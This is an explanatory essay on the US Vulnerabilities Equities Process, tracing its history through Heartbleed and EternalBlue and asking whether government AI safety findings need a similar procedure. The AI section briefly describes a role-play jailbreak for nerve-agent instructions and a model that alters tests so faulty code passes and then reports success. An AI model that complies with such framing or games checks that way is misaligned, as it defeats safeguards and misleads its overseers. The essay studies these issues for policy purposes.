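# The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process as a model for handling AI safety findings

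## Software vulnerabilities and the origins of the equities process

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is the procedure the US government uses to decide what to do with a software flaw that it knows about and the software's maker does not. Officials from several agencies weigh whether to tell the maker, who can then repair the flaw, or to keep it secret for intelligence, military or police use. The process dates from 2010, became publicly known in 2014, and has had a public charter, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, since November 2017. Government testers now also find weaknesses in AI models, which raises the question of whether those findings need a comparable procedure.

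### A flaw, an exploit and a patch

Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that became public on 7 April 2014, is a simple example of a software vulnerability. OpenSSL is a free code library that many websites use to encrypt traffic between themselves and their visitors. One of its functions lets a computer check that the other end of a connection is still there by sending a short word, stating its length, and getting the same word back. The faulty versions of OpenSSL never compared the stated length with the real one. A visitor could send a four-letter word, claim it was tens of thousands of characters long, and receive the four letters along with whatever was next to them in the server's memory. Sometimes that included passwords or encryption keys.

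The missing check in OpenSSL was a vulnerability, a weakness in an information system that someone could exploit. As long as neither OpenSSL's developers nor the public knew about it, it was a zero-day vulnerability, so named because the developers have had zero days to fix it. An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a vulnerability, such as a program that sends a request whose stated length exceeds its real length. The patch, or repair, was a short addition to the code that made the server ignore such requests. A patch protects only the machines whose operators install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was, so an exploit can stay useful for months against anyone who is slow to update.

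An intelligence agency can use a flaw like this to read the memory of a foreign ministry's server without a password, but banks, hospitals and government offices at home run the same library. Codebreakers did not always have this problem. When the Allies broke Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, the American machine SIGABA remained as secure as before because the two had separate designs. Today an agency's targets use the same phones, routers and operating systems as the people it protects, and in practice a vendor cannot send a fix for a shared product to only one side.

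US officials use the word "equity" for an agency's stake in what happens to a vulnerability. An agency that defends networks has an equity in getting the flaw repaired, while one that collects intelligence has an equity in leaving it open. The National Security Agency (NSA) has both, since it spies on foreign communications and also secures government systems. Disclosing a flaw means telling the vendor so that the vendor can fix it. This is usually done through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes only after the vendor has had time to prepare a patch. Retaining a flaw means keeping it secret for government use. Official documents call these choices "disseminate" and "restrict". An agency may also retain a flaw temporarily, exploiting it for some months before reporting it.

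### "Nobody but us"

The NSA's traditional answer to the conflict is called "nobody but us", or NOBUS, and it allows a flaw to stay open if only the United States could exploit it. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, gave the example of a weakness in encryption that still takes "four acres of Cray computers" (supercomputers) to exploit. He argued that if no other country has the machines, the agency has no ethical or legal duty to get the weakness fixed and may use it to protect Americans. Heartbleed would have failed this test because anyone able to write a short program and reach a website could have exploited it.

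The argument holds only if no one else can exploit the flaw, which the NSA can rarely check. Rival services hide what they can do, and a judgment that was right one year may be wrong the next. Someone else may also discover the same flaw independently, which is called rediscovery, without the NSA finding out. The argument is especially weak for flaws bought on the commercial market, because a broker who sells one to the NSA can sell it again to another government. Flaws can also be exposed by theft, as the NSA learned when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published its hacking tools in 2016 and 2017. Finally, the agency that judges whether a flaw is safe to keep is often the one that wants to use it, which is a fairly strong reason for giving other agencies a voice.

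### From the 2008 directive to the 2010 policy

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) grew out of a plan for offensive operations. On 8 January 2008, President George W. Bush issued a secret cybersecurity order, National Security Presidential Directive 54/Homeland Security Presidential Directive 23 (NSPD-54/HSPD-23). *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose, That Is the Question* (Polley, 2022), a doctoral dissertation on the VEP, traces the need for the order to growing cyber threats, including "Titan Rain", a series of intrusions into American and British government networks that observers largely attributed to Chinese state-sponsored hackers.

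Much of the White House directive *NSPD-54* concerns the defence of federal networks, but paragraph 49 gave five senior officials, including the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, 120 days to submit a joint plan for using "offensive capabilities to defend U.S. information systems". The paragraph does not mention software vulnerabilities, but the resulting plan addressed them, and a working group under the Director of National Intelligence turned that part of the plan into a government-wide policy. None of this was public at the time. The NSA released the directive only in June 2014, after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, had spent five years seeking it under the Freedom of Information Act. Aftergood (2014) pointed out in *NSA Releases NSPD-54 on Cybersecurity Policy* that most of the text had been unclassified all along.

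The policy took effect on 16 February 2010. The U.S. government released the text in 2015, with many passages redacted, under the title *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities*. Several agencies already had their own procedures, but the document notes that the government had "no comprehensive common policy" for the problem.

Under the new rules, an agency had to submit any vulnerability that was both newly discovered and not publicly known. The NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, the agency's defensive side, served as executive secretariat and had instructions to stay neutral. It had until the end of the next working day to circulate the submission. Technical experts from the interested agencies then discussed the vulnerability and recommended a decision. Ideally, an Equities Review Board of senior officials would ratify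 their recommendation. If the board's members could not agree, they decided by majority vote, and an agency on the losing side could appeal.

Two provisions of the 2010 policy were more important than their placement suggests. Agencies did not have to submit vulnerabilities they had discovered before the policy took effect, although the drafters expected them to volunteer old flaws that posed especially serious risks. An agency could therefore keep any vulnerability it already held in February 2010 without review. Agencies also could not share a vulnerability outside the government until the process was complete, except to protect networks under active attack. In all other cases, a slow review prolonged secrecy, even for a flaw that everyone would eventually agree to disclose.

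Agencies probably made little use of the process in its early years. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that later sued for the policy, concluded that the government had apparently failed to put it into practice in any substantial way. EFF pointed out that experts appointed by President Obama felt it necessary in 2013 to recommend disclosure "in almost all instances for widely used code". Ari Schwartz, senior director for cybersecurity at the National Security Council until October 2015, gave a similar account at a panel where he spoke in favour of the process. According to The CyberWire's summary of the panel, *The Vulnerabilities Equities Program*, the government became truly serious about the process only after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked NSA documents in 2013. This account is more credible because both a plaintiff and a defender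 of the process support it.

### Heartbleed and the questions of 2014

In April 2014 Bloomberg News reported that the government had known about the Heartbleed flaw for two years and had exploited it. Courthouse News says this report prompted EFF's later lawsuit. The NSA, the White House and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence all said that no one in the government had known of the flaw before it became public. The intelligence director's office added that the White House had "reinvigorated" an interagency process for deciding when to share vulnerabilities, and the public heard its name, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for the first time. *NSC backs disclosing software vulnerabilities* (2014) reported that the National Security Council, which advises the president, went further that Saturday, saying the government should disclose flaws in commercial and open-source software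 unless it had a clear national security or law enforcement need to withhold them.

On 28 April the president's cybersecurity coordinator set out the reasoning in a blog post, *Heartbleed* (Daniel, 2014). Daniel repeated that the government had not known about the bug beforehand, then described the trade-off. Disclosing a flaw can mean giving up intelligence that might stop a terrorist attack or the theft of American intellectual property. But a "huge stockpile" of undisclosed flaws would leave the public unprotected and would not serve national security either.

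He listed nine things he wanted to know whenever an agency proposed to withhold a vulnerability for a time. Four concern exposure:

- how widely critical infrastructure, the economy and national security systems depend on the vulnerable product
- whether the flaw poses a significant risk if it stays unpatched
- how much harm a hostile state or criminal group could do with it
- how likely the government would be to notice someone else exploiting it

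Three more concern the value of the flaw to the government:

- how badly it needs the intelligence
- whether it could get the same intelligence in another way
- whether it could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it

The remaining two are how likely someone else is to discover the flaw, and whether anyone can patch it or otherwise reduce the risk.

The list improves on "nobody but us" because it treats rediscovery as a matter of probability and makes agencies argue that the government needs the intelligence. But Daniel wrote that there were "no hard and fast rules" and gave no weights, so two officials could answer all nine questions identically and still disagree about what to do. He gave an assurance that the process leaned toward disclosure, which readers had to take on trust. EFF later observed that, despite talk of a reinvigorated policy, none of the documents the government released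 in EFF's lawsuit appeared to be newer than 2010.

### The lawsuit over the 2010 policy

EFF asked the NSA and the intelligence director's office for the policy soon after the Heartbleed denial, and sued under the Freedom of Information Act in 2014. The government first said it had classified the entire document. In September 2015, a few weeks before EFF was due to challenge that claim in court, the government released a copy with every reference to offensive use blacked out.

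Some of this secrecy was hard to defend. EFF showed that two words blacked out on the first page were already public in the copy of NSPD-54 released the year before. Comparing the two texts shows that the words were "offensive capabilities". Government lawyers had argued that merely acknowledging offensive use could seriously damage national security. In January 2016 the government dropped that argument and released a fuller version, which acknowledged that a newly found flaw may present "competing 'equities'" for the government's offensive and defensive missions, and that police as well as intelligence services might want to use such a flaw.

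The *Order re Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2016), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, upheld all the remaining redactions. Judge Richard Seeborg had read the complete classified document in private and found that the government had never officially acknowledged the information behind the main redactions. He saw no sign of bad faith. He also let the government withhold the names of some of its small components, though he called that question close.

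Any further openness had to come from the executive branch. In June 2016, Schwartz and Robert Knake, another former White House cybersecurity official, wrote a report for Harvard's Belfer Center. They argued that the guiding principles and a high-level map of the process "can and should be public", according to The Intercept's *Ex-White House Officials Criticize Vague Rules Around Disclosure of Hacking Tools* (2016). The November 2017 charter largely did what they asked. By then the policy was more than seven years old, and most of what the public knew about it had come from a press controversy and a lawsuit.

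### Findings about AI models

Governments have since begun to collect another kind of sensitive knowledge, AI safety findings. An AI safety finding is evidence from testing that an AI model has a weakness, a dangerous capability or a harmful tendency. One weakness is susceptibility to a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give answers or take actions its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent but answer in full when the user presents the request as a scene from a play. A model that can break into a company's network from start to finish without human help has a dangerous capability, even if it would normally refuse to do so. A harmful tendency is something harmful that a model tends to do without being asked, such as altering the tests in a programming task so that its faulty code passes and then reporting success.

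The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Department of Commerce, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) are two government bodies that test AI models for vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks. Neither is an intelligence agency, but intelligence agencies could have an interest, or "equity", in what they find. A jailbreak for an AI system that a foreign ministry uses might be worth as much to a spy as a flaw in the ministry's mail server. The same jailbreak would expose every other user of the model.

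These findings are different from the flaws that AI models discover in other software, though the two are easily confused. If a model reads OpenSSL's code and spots another missing check, it has found an ordinary vulnerability. OpenSSL's developers can patch it, and if a US agency learns of it before they do, the VEP applies just as it would if a human had found the flaw. A model weakness is a flaw in the AI model itself, and the model's developer has to deal with it. One test can reveal both. If a tester uses a jailbreak to make a model hunt for bugs and gets back a working exploit for a mail server, the tester has found a vulnerability that the mail server's vendor needs to know about and a model weakness that concerns the AI company.

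The US government has had a written policy since 2010 on who decides what to do with a software vulnerability, such as a flaw in a mail server. The question is harder for a jailbreak of an AI model. If a government body holds one, who decides whether to tell the developer, other governments or the public, and whether an agency may keep it for its own use?

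## The 2017 charter from submission to decision

The charter that the U.S. government published on 15 November 2017 replaced the 2010 policy and appears to still be in force. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, September 2026) discusses the process as current practice and calls for changes to it because of the number of flaws AI is expected to find. The charter binds every part of the federal government, including the armed forces and contractors. It covers commercial software, open-source code, the government's own systems and the industrial controls that run power and water supplies.

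### The default and the people who apply it

The charter's default is for agencies to tell vendors about the flaws they find, "absent a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using them for lawful intelligence, police or national security work. The word "demonstrable" puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants secrecy, and "overriding" implies that the flaw should be disclosed when the interests are evenly balanced. But the charter defines neither word, so in practice the officials deciding each case set the standard. The Trump administration's accompanying fact sheet, *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, adds that disclosure serves the national interest in "the vast majority" of cases.

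*Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (Sauter, 2017) reprints a statement by Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, on why the government would not disclose every flaw. He called full disclosure "tantamount to unilateral disarmament" because rival states and criminals would go on collecting flaws. He added that the United States cannot see which flaws its rivals are finding, so the ones it discloses are unlikely to be the ones they use. The same uncertainty also weakens the "nobody but us" argument for keeping flaws secret.

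The Equities Review Board decides individual cases. Its ten members are the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. Several members represent more than one interest. The Defense Department's representation includes US Cyber Command and the spying and defensive sides of the NSA. Homeland Security's includes the Secret Service, which investigates crimes, and the centre that helps organisations defend their networks. Other agencies can join a discussion if they have a stake in the flaw, as the health department might for a flaw in hospital scanners.

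Vendors and their customers have no seat on the board. In *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*, the law firm Wiley attributed this to the review being internal to the government. A company whose product is under discussion therefore cannot tell the board how quickly it could produce a patch or how many customers would install it, so officials have to estimate both.

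The VEP Director, on the National Security Council (NSC) staff, is responsible for making the process work. The director is the cybersecurity coordinator "or an equivalent successor", which in 2017 meant Joyce. Judging by job title, the closest match in 2025 was Alexei Bulazel, the NSC's senior director for cyber. He wanted to normalise offensive hacking, according to Defense One's *Top NSC official wants to normalize offensive hacking as tool of US might* (2025). The charter gives the director no vote, but if officials elsewhere in the president's executive office have a policy concern about a decision, the director arranges further discussion with the board.

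The NSA remains the Executive Secretariat, and its duties include keeping the records and writing an annual report. It must be neutral even though it answers to the Secretary of Defense, and this arrangement invites suspicion that it favors retaining vulnerabilities. The NSA's director can give the job to another agency if that agency's head agrees.

### Which flaws enter the process

Suppose an American company has sold four million routers of one model. Households, dental practices and county offices use them, and so does an office abroad that buys missile parts for a hostile government. In February 2027 an NSA analyst finds that the router's login page doesn't check how long a password is. Anyone who submits a very long one can overwrite part of the router's memory and make it run their commands without logging in.

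As under the 2010 policy, a vulnerability enters the process only if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The cut-off date for "newly discovered" is still 16 February 2010. A vulnerability is publicly known if the vendor knows about it or if information about it is in the public domain, for example on the internet or in a trade journal. The analyst's discovery meets both conditions.

The charter counts a flaw as "publicly known" even if only the vendor knows about it. Suppose a customer had reported the login problem to the router company in January, and the company had told no one and expected to need six months to fix it. The NSA would not have to submit the flaw and could use it until the patch arrived without asking any other agency. This is partly reasonable, because the board mainly decides whether to tell the vendor, which already knows. But the company might not know how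 serious the flaw is or that a foreign service is already using it, and the charter does not require anyone to review whether the government should share this information.

Agreements with outsiders can also keep a flaw from the board. The NSA might have bought the router flaw from a broker whose contract forbids disclosure, or received it from an allied intelligence service on the same terms. Under the charter, non-disclosure agreements and similar arrangements may limit what the government can reveal. The charter also allows agencies to leave certain categories of flaw out of the review, described only generally as cases that involve partner agreements or sensitive operations. The details are in Annex C, which is classified.

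An agency that relies on one of these exceptions catalogues the flaw internally and reports it directly to the board's chair. The other members receive a count of the excepted flaws from each agency. The Commerce Department could not tell from a count alone whether an excepted flaw was in an obscure foreign radio or in a router its own staff used. The charter does not require the government to publish the count.

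Another exclusion is meant to speed up disclosure. The board does not review a flaw found by security researchers, or by a team responding to a break-in, if the intention is to disclose it rapidly. A researcher who reported the router flaw to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend American networks, would want CISA to contact the company at once rather than wait for ten agencies to consider other uses for the flaw. CISA can do this through VINCE, an online platform that Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes as the main disclosure tool in CISA's coordinated-disclosure programme.

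Finally, the charter lists four kinds of weakness that do not count as vulnerabilities for the purposes of the review. The router can illustrate all of them:

- **Misconfiguration.** The owner has turned off the password because it was a nuisance.
- **Misuse of available features.** An intruder uses the router's ordinary remote-control function to redirect a victim's traffic.
- **Misuse of engineering tools.** Someone uses the maker's own repair software to install altered code.
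- **No security by design.** An old model obeys anyone who connects to it, because its designers never gave it a login page.

These exclusions keep the board from spending time on systems that their owners set up carelessly and on products that work as their makers intended. An agency can still use any of these routes to break into a network, and the VEP does not require it to get permission to keep them secret. If applied to AI, the exclusion for available features could leave out jailbreaks, which often work through a model's ordinary text box.

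The charter is not meant to stop an agency from acting immediately to protect its network or from warning an organisation under attack. Any agency that finds a flaw in NSA-approved encryption must report it to the NSA, which takes responsibility for the flaw and submits it to the process.

### The router flaw on the calendar

An agency must submit a qualifying flaw "as soon as is practicable". This sets no fixed deadline, so the agency could spend weeks confirming that the attack works before submitting the flaw. The submission must describe the flaw, identify the affected products and recommend either disclosure or retention. The timed part of the process starts when the secretariat acknowledges receiving the submission.

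Suppose this happens on Monday 1 March 2027 and the board meets on the third Wednesday of each month. The table shows the last permitted day for each step, both if all the agencies agree to disclose and if they disagree. All the charter's limits are in business days.

| Step | Limit | Agencies agree | Agencies disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat notifies the agencies | 1 day | 2 March | 2 March |
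| Agencies claim an equity and respond | 5 days | 9 March | 9 March |
| Experts try to settle the disagreement | 7 days | Not needed | 18 March |
| Board decides | Monthly meeting | 17 March | 21 April |
| Losing agency may contest | 5 days | Not needed | 28 April |
| Company learns of the flaw | 7 days, when possible | 26 March | 7 May, if no one contests |

In the simple case, the NSA recommends disclosure, and every agency that claims an equity concurs by 9 March. The board ratifies the recommendation on 17 March and the company hears by 26 March, less than four weeks after the timeline began. The charter provides for a shorter timeline where agencies agree but does not specify how much shorter, and the board can convene before its monthly meeting if the need is immediate. If the board ratified the recommendation on 9 March, the company would hear by 18 March.

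Suppose the NSA recommends retention because of the missile-parts office, and Homeland Security objects. The NSA's experts have until 18 March to reach agreement with Homeland Security, in discussions that include the secretariat. They fail, so they draw up options for the board. The board met on 17 March and next meets on 21 April, unless someone persuades it to convene early. If its members still cannot agree, they vote. The 2010 policy provided for a majority vote, but the 2017 charter does not specify the majority needed or whether each of the ten bodies has one vote.

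If the vote favours disclosure, the result remains preliminary for another five business days, during which the Defense Department can contest it on the NSA's behalf. If the department does not, the decision becomes final on 28 April, and the NSA should tell the company by 7 May. That is almost ten weeks after the process started, and it could take longer because the charter says "when possible".

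If the Defense Department does contest the vote, no deadline applies. The charter sends the dispute to the NSC under the rules in NSPM-4, a presidential memorandum of April 2017. Those rules are out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), on the security of military and intelligence systems, sets up its policy committee under a newer memorandum, NSPM-1 of January 2025. An appeal over the router would presumably go through the newer structure too.

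In *The Purge*, Curlee (2026), a former official, argues that the mass removal of NSC staff in 2025 broke the system for coordinating agencies. If she is right, and the damage extends to cyber policy, an appeal could sit for a long time before anyone at the NSC takes it up.

A flaw stays secret while an appeal is unresolved, whichever side brings it. The charter delays disclosure until the NSC has settled the matter if the Defense Department contests a vote to disclose, while an appeal by Homeland Security against a vote to retain leaves no decision to release the flaw. Either way, the company isn't told during the appeal, and an agency that wants to keep using the flaw gains time even if it eventually loses.

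Once a decision to disclose is final, the submitting agency contacts the vendor, since it presumably knows the flaw best. It may ask another agency to do this instead, as the NSA might prefer if a call from an intelligence service would raise awkward questions. The agency then has to follow up, and if the vendor refuses to fix the flaw or moves too slowly for the risk, the agency notifies the secretariat. The government may then take other steps to reduce the danger, but the charter does not specify them.

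### Answering the Annex B questions

Annex B lists 25 considerations for agencies to weigh, most of them written as questions. Sixteen are defensive, seven concern intelligence, police and military operations, one is commercial and one is international. Officials may consider other matters, and should think about the near future as well as the present. The answers below are for the router.

**Defensive considerations.** The router is common, and the flaw affects every version of its software. Criminals would want to exploit the flaw because a hijacked router can hide the source of an attack on someone else. An attacker needs only a connection to the login page, without a password or a second flaw. That page is reachable from anywhere on the internet if the router's owner has switched on remote management, and otherwise only from the local network. Someone else could well find the flaw, since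 entering overly long input is one of the first things bug hunters try. The consequences are serious for a dental practice that sends patient records through the router and relies on it to keep intruders out.

One of several questions about what happens after disclosure is whether attackers will study the patch to find the flaw and use it against people who have not updated. For the router they almost certainly would, because comparing the old software with the new would reveal the added length check. They might also do so quickly. In Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST CEO Calls for Global CVE Collaboration amid AI Vulnerability Tsunami* (2026), Chris Gibson, head of the incident-response alliance FIRST, said that the mean time to exploit was now measured in hours, according to a website tracking zero-day vulnerabilities. He was speaking in an interview, not reporting a study of patches, but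 his remark suggests that slow updating has become more dangerous.

The answers on mitigation are mixed. Owners can protect themselves from attacks over the internet by switching off remote management, as much security advice already recommends. Suppose the company would patch three million of the routers automatically but no longer supports the other million, an older version. Those would stay vulnerable until their owners threw them away. Government offices have the same difficulty with old equipment. According to the security policy newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), a federal directive gave agencies until 5 May 2026 just to list the unsupported devices at the edges of their networks. Another question in Annex B is whether defenders could detect someone else exploiting the flaw. They probably could not with home routers, which keep few records.

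A poor patching rate can make secrecy look safer than disclosure, even without counting the flaw's value for intelligence. Disclosure would protect three million of the four million routers and expose the other million to attackers who study the patch. Secrecy exposes all four million, but only if someone else finds the flaw. If the chance of that happening while the routers are in use is *p*, secrecy exposes an average of 4 million × *p* routers, against one million under disclosure. Disclosure is therefore better for defence when *p* is above 25 per cent, the share of routers that no one will patch.

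This rough calculation leaves out the harm each break-in would do, the delay before patches arrive, and the chance that owners of old routers will replace them if warned. The charter directs the board to use "repeatable techniques or methodologies" as far as is practical, and lists prevalence, reliance and severity as factors to assess, but it contains no such formula.

**Operational considerations.** The NSA could use the flaw to read some of the missile-parts office's traffic and see whom it contacts. No one has used the flaw yet, so it has no demonstrated value, and its future value would disappear if the office bought different routers. Annex B gives particular attention to targets that rank high in the government's intelligence priorities and to the protection of soldiers and civilians, so a missile programme would count heavily. Annex B also covers alternative ways to get the intelligence.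 Suppose the NSA already gets part of the same information by intercepting some of the office's telephone calls. Disclosing the flaw would reveal little about the agency's methods, since any competent researcher could have found it.

**Commercial considerations.** Under this heading, reviewers consider only how the government's relations with industry would suffer if its knowledge of the flaw came out. A router company that learned the NSA had kept the flaw secret for two years might stop cooperating on other matters, and foreign customers might start to distrust American equipment. Reviewers have to count the company's and its customers' losses from a break-in under the defensive heading instead.

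**International considerations.** The last question is the same one, applied to foreign relations. If allied governments use the router in their consulates, they would have reason to be angry that the US government knew about the flaw and left them exposed. Warning them privately reduces that risk, but each additional country that knows makes a leak more likely.

On these facts the board should probably disclose the flaw. The NSA can demonstrate an interest in the missile-parts office, but that interest is hard to call overriding when telephone intercepts already supply part of the information and someone else may well find the flaw. The case for keeping it secret would be stronger if the router were the only way to learn about an imminent shipment. The considerations in Annex B are unweighted, as were the nine questions Daniel published in 2014. Annex B also omits one of Daniel's more useful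 questions, whether the government could use a flaw briefly and then disclose it. The charter does describe retention as temporary, so an official could still raise the idea.

### Options between disclosure and secrecy

The board can also choose something between telling the company and keeping the flaw entirely secret. The charter gives four examples, which would work as follows for the router:

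- The government could advise hospitals and county offices to switch off remote management without explaining why. This would block attacks from the internet, but a careful reader might guess that something was wrong with the login page.
- It could limit its own use of the flaw, for instance by allowing the NSA to enter the missile-parts office's router and no others. This reduces the number of people who might notice the exploit at work, while leaving the public as exposed as before.
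- It could warn American and allied government offices at a classified level so that they could replace their routers. Households and dental practices would not hear about it.
- It could inform the company indirectly. The charter does not explain how, but an agency might pass the details through an intermediary so that the company never learned who had found the flaw.

Only the indirect route gets the flaw fixed. The other three can reduce the damage from retention, but they would leave most of the four million owners with a vulnerable router. An agency that opposes disclosure could present any of those three as a compromise, so the board needs to check how many users the proposal would protect.

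### After a decision to retain

If the board decides to keep the router flaw secret, it has to reassess the decision every year until the government discloses the flaw, the flaw becomes publicly known, or someone removes the danger in another way. By April 2028 the answers to the Annex B questions might have changed. The missile-parts office might have moved to new premises with different equipment, or a researcher might have given a conference talk about similar flaws in other routers. In the meantime the NSA has to discuss with the other agencies how to reduce the risk, and those discussions can include people outside the government.

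Attackers can exploit a known flaw within hours, so the charter has a faster rule for emergencies. If an agency discovers "ongoing malicious cyber activity" that exploits a retained flaw, it must report this to the secretariat immediately, and discussions must begin by the next business day. The agencies must then quickly agree on disclosure or another way to reduce the harm, or take the matter to the board.

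This rule reopens the case but does not require disclosure or set a date for a decision. It also depends on someone noticing the attack. If criminals began using the router flaw in June 2027, the victims might notice only a slow connection, and the government might not learn the cause until the next annual review or later.

The emergency rule applies only once malicious activity is under way, so it also does not cover a stolen exploit that has not yet been used. Suppose an intruder copied the NSA's router exploit from one of the agency's own computers. The NSA would know that someone else knew about the flaw, and the board could convene early to discuss it. But the charter would not oblige the NSA to report the theft to the secretariat or to warn the router company before the first attack.

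## EternalBlue, a retained vulnerability that was stolen

EternalBlue is a hacking tool that the NSA reportedly used against Windows computers for more than five years. The Shadow Brokers group published it in April 2017. By the end of June it had been used in two worldwide attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, which the US and British governments later blamed on North Korea and Russia respectively. The NSA's use of the tool, the leak and both attacks all happened under the 2010 policy. The new charter came out some months later.

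### The flaw in Windows file sharing

Windows computers in the same office can open each other's files through a feature called Server Message Block (SMB). A computer with SMB switched on listens for requests from other machines. EternalBlue exploited a mistake in the oldest version, SMBv1, which mishandled certain malformed requests. Whoever sent one could run commands on the computer that received it, without a password and without anyone at the other end clicking on anything. *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017), published by the Department of Homeland Security's warning service, US-CERT, told users that a remote attacker could "take control of an affected system".

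Most of what the public knows about the NSA's use of EternalBlue comes from former employees who spoke anonymously to the Washington Post in May 2017, in a report the Daily Herald reprinted as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. One called the intelligence haul "unreal", and another compared using the tool to "fishing with dynamite". Former employees also said that early versions crashed so many targets that staff nicknamed the tool "EternalBlueScreen", after the blue screen Windows shows when it fails, and that a senior supervisor had to approve each target. The NSA made the tool more stable over the next few years.

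Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. One former employee said that if a target had noticed the exploit and turned it on the United States, "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable". According to the report, the agency kept using it anyway for more than five years, so it must have had the flaw by the spring of 2012.

The NSA did not respond to the Post's requests for comment. Microsoft said publicly that the exploits behind WannaCry came from the NSA, but Richard Ledgett, the agency's deputy director from January 2014 to April 2017, wrote only that the agency had "allegedly developed" the tools. The dates of the patch, the leak and the attacks are on the public record, but the accounts of the five years of use, the internal debate and the NSA's warning to Microsoft come from the Post's unnamed sources.

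### From the first leak to the patch

The Shadow Brokers put their first set of exploits online in August 2016. Healey, in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, says the affected products included equipment from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet that American companies and critical infrastructure relied on for protection. Officials at first suspected another leaker like Snowden, or Russian hackers inside the NSA's headquarters. By September, officials leading the FBI's investigation had discounted both theories, according to Fortune (2016). Former officials told the Post that the tools were identical to ones allegedly taken by Harold Martin, a former NSA contractor. Martin's arrest became public that October, but when the Post published its report, it was still unclear how the Shadow Brokers got their copies.

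A former senior official said the August release had "degraded" the intelligence value of the exploits, so the Obama administration decided that the NSA would alert the affected vendors. His remark does not make clear whether this decision covered EternalBlue. The Daily Herald report also says that the NSA "eventually" warned Microsoft after learning that someone had stolen the tool, but gives no date. If the agency learned of the theft that summer, when it discovered the breach, Microsoft could have had up to about seven months to prepare a patch.

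Microsoft released the patch, MS17-010, on 14 March 2017. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) pointed out two details consistent with a private warning from the NSA. The Shadow Brokers had listed their tools in January, so the NSA had reason to expect a further release, and Microsoft credited no one with finding these flaws, although it thanked many people for other fixes that month. But Microsoft told reporters in April that nobody except journalists had contacted it "in relation to the materials released by Shadow Brokers", according to Nextgov's *Microsoft says it's all patched up* (2017). That statement does not rule out an earlier warning about the flaw itself.

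Two days after the patch, US-CERT urged users to install it and referred them to an advisory from the NSA's defensive side on removing SMBv1. Its notice did not mention a stolen exploit. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, told the Post that the NSA had done its part by informing Microsoft, but that no senior official had then publicly said that "this one is very serious". Such a warning might have persuaded more people to update, but it might also have alerted attackers to which of that month's patches to study first.

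The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April (CISA, *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits*, 2017). Microsoft replied in *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) that it had already fixed most of the flaws behind the leaked tools, including the one EternalBlue used. Users who installed updates promptly had the fix a month before the leak. Everyone else now faced a finished exploit that even a novice could use, whereas building one from a description of the flaw would have taken time and skill.

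### WannaCry

WannaCry struck on 12 May 2017, 28 days after the leak and 59 days after the patch. It was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. Its makers had combined EternalBlue with code that spread the program between machines without human help. Late that day Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, activated a kill switch. WannaCry tried to contact a particular web domain before encrypting a computer's files. Once that domain responded, newly infected machines stayed usable.

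WannaCry affected more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries, according to MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017). The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), by the British government's auditors, gives lower figures of more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, wrote that the attack had "cost billions", according to Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is 'Directly Responsible' for the WannaCry Cyber Attack* (2017).

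The auditors found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, which run hospitals and other services, although the NHS was not a specific target. The attack locked staff out of devices at 34 of these trusts. Most of the other 46 had trouble because they shut systems down as a precaution or shared records with an infected trust. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The NHS counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated a total of about 19,500. At least 139 patients had an urgent appointment for suspected cancer cancelled. NHS organisations did not report any cases of harm to patients.

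The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) estimates that WannaCry cost the NHS £92 million. Of this, £19 million was lost patient care, and almost all the rest was IT work in the weeks after the attack. Nobody had systematically recorded the IT spending, so the department estimated it from the size of each organisation and how badly the attack disrupted it. Alford's *NHS cyber-attacks could delay life-saving care and cost millions* reports an estimate of almost £6 million by researchers at Imperial College London, but this covers only reduced activity at the hospitals that WannaCry infected directly, so the two figures are not estimates of the same total.

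British officials blamed North Korea for WannaCry in October 2017, according to The Hill's *WH: Kim Jong Un behind massive WannaCry malware attack*. The White House did the same in December, with support from Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan. Bossert cited technical links to earlier North Korean hacking tools and said he could not share some of the evidence. He thought the attackers mainly wanted to cause havoc, since paying the ransom did not unlock the victims' files.

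### NotPetya

NotPetya followed in June 2017, about three months after the patch was released and after WannaCry had shown why it mattered. The attack still did billions of dollars in damage, according to the White House, which called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reported that the shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million and that the food company Mondelez was also a victim. The security firm ESET estimated that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine. Britain and then the United States blamed the Russian military on 15 February 2018.

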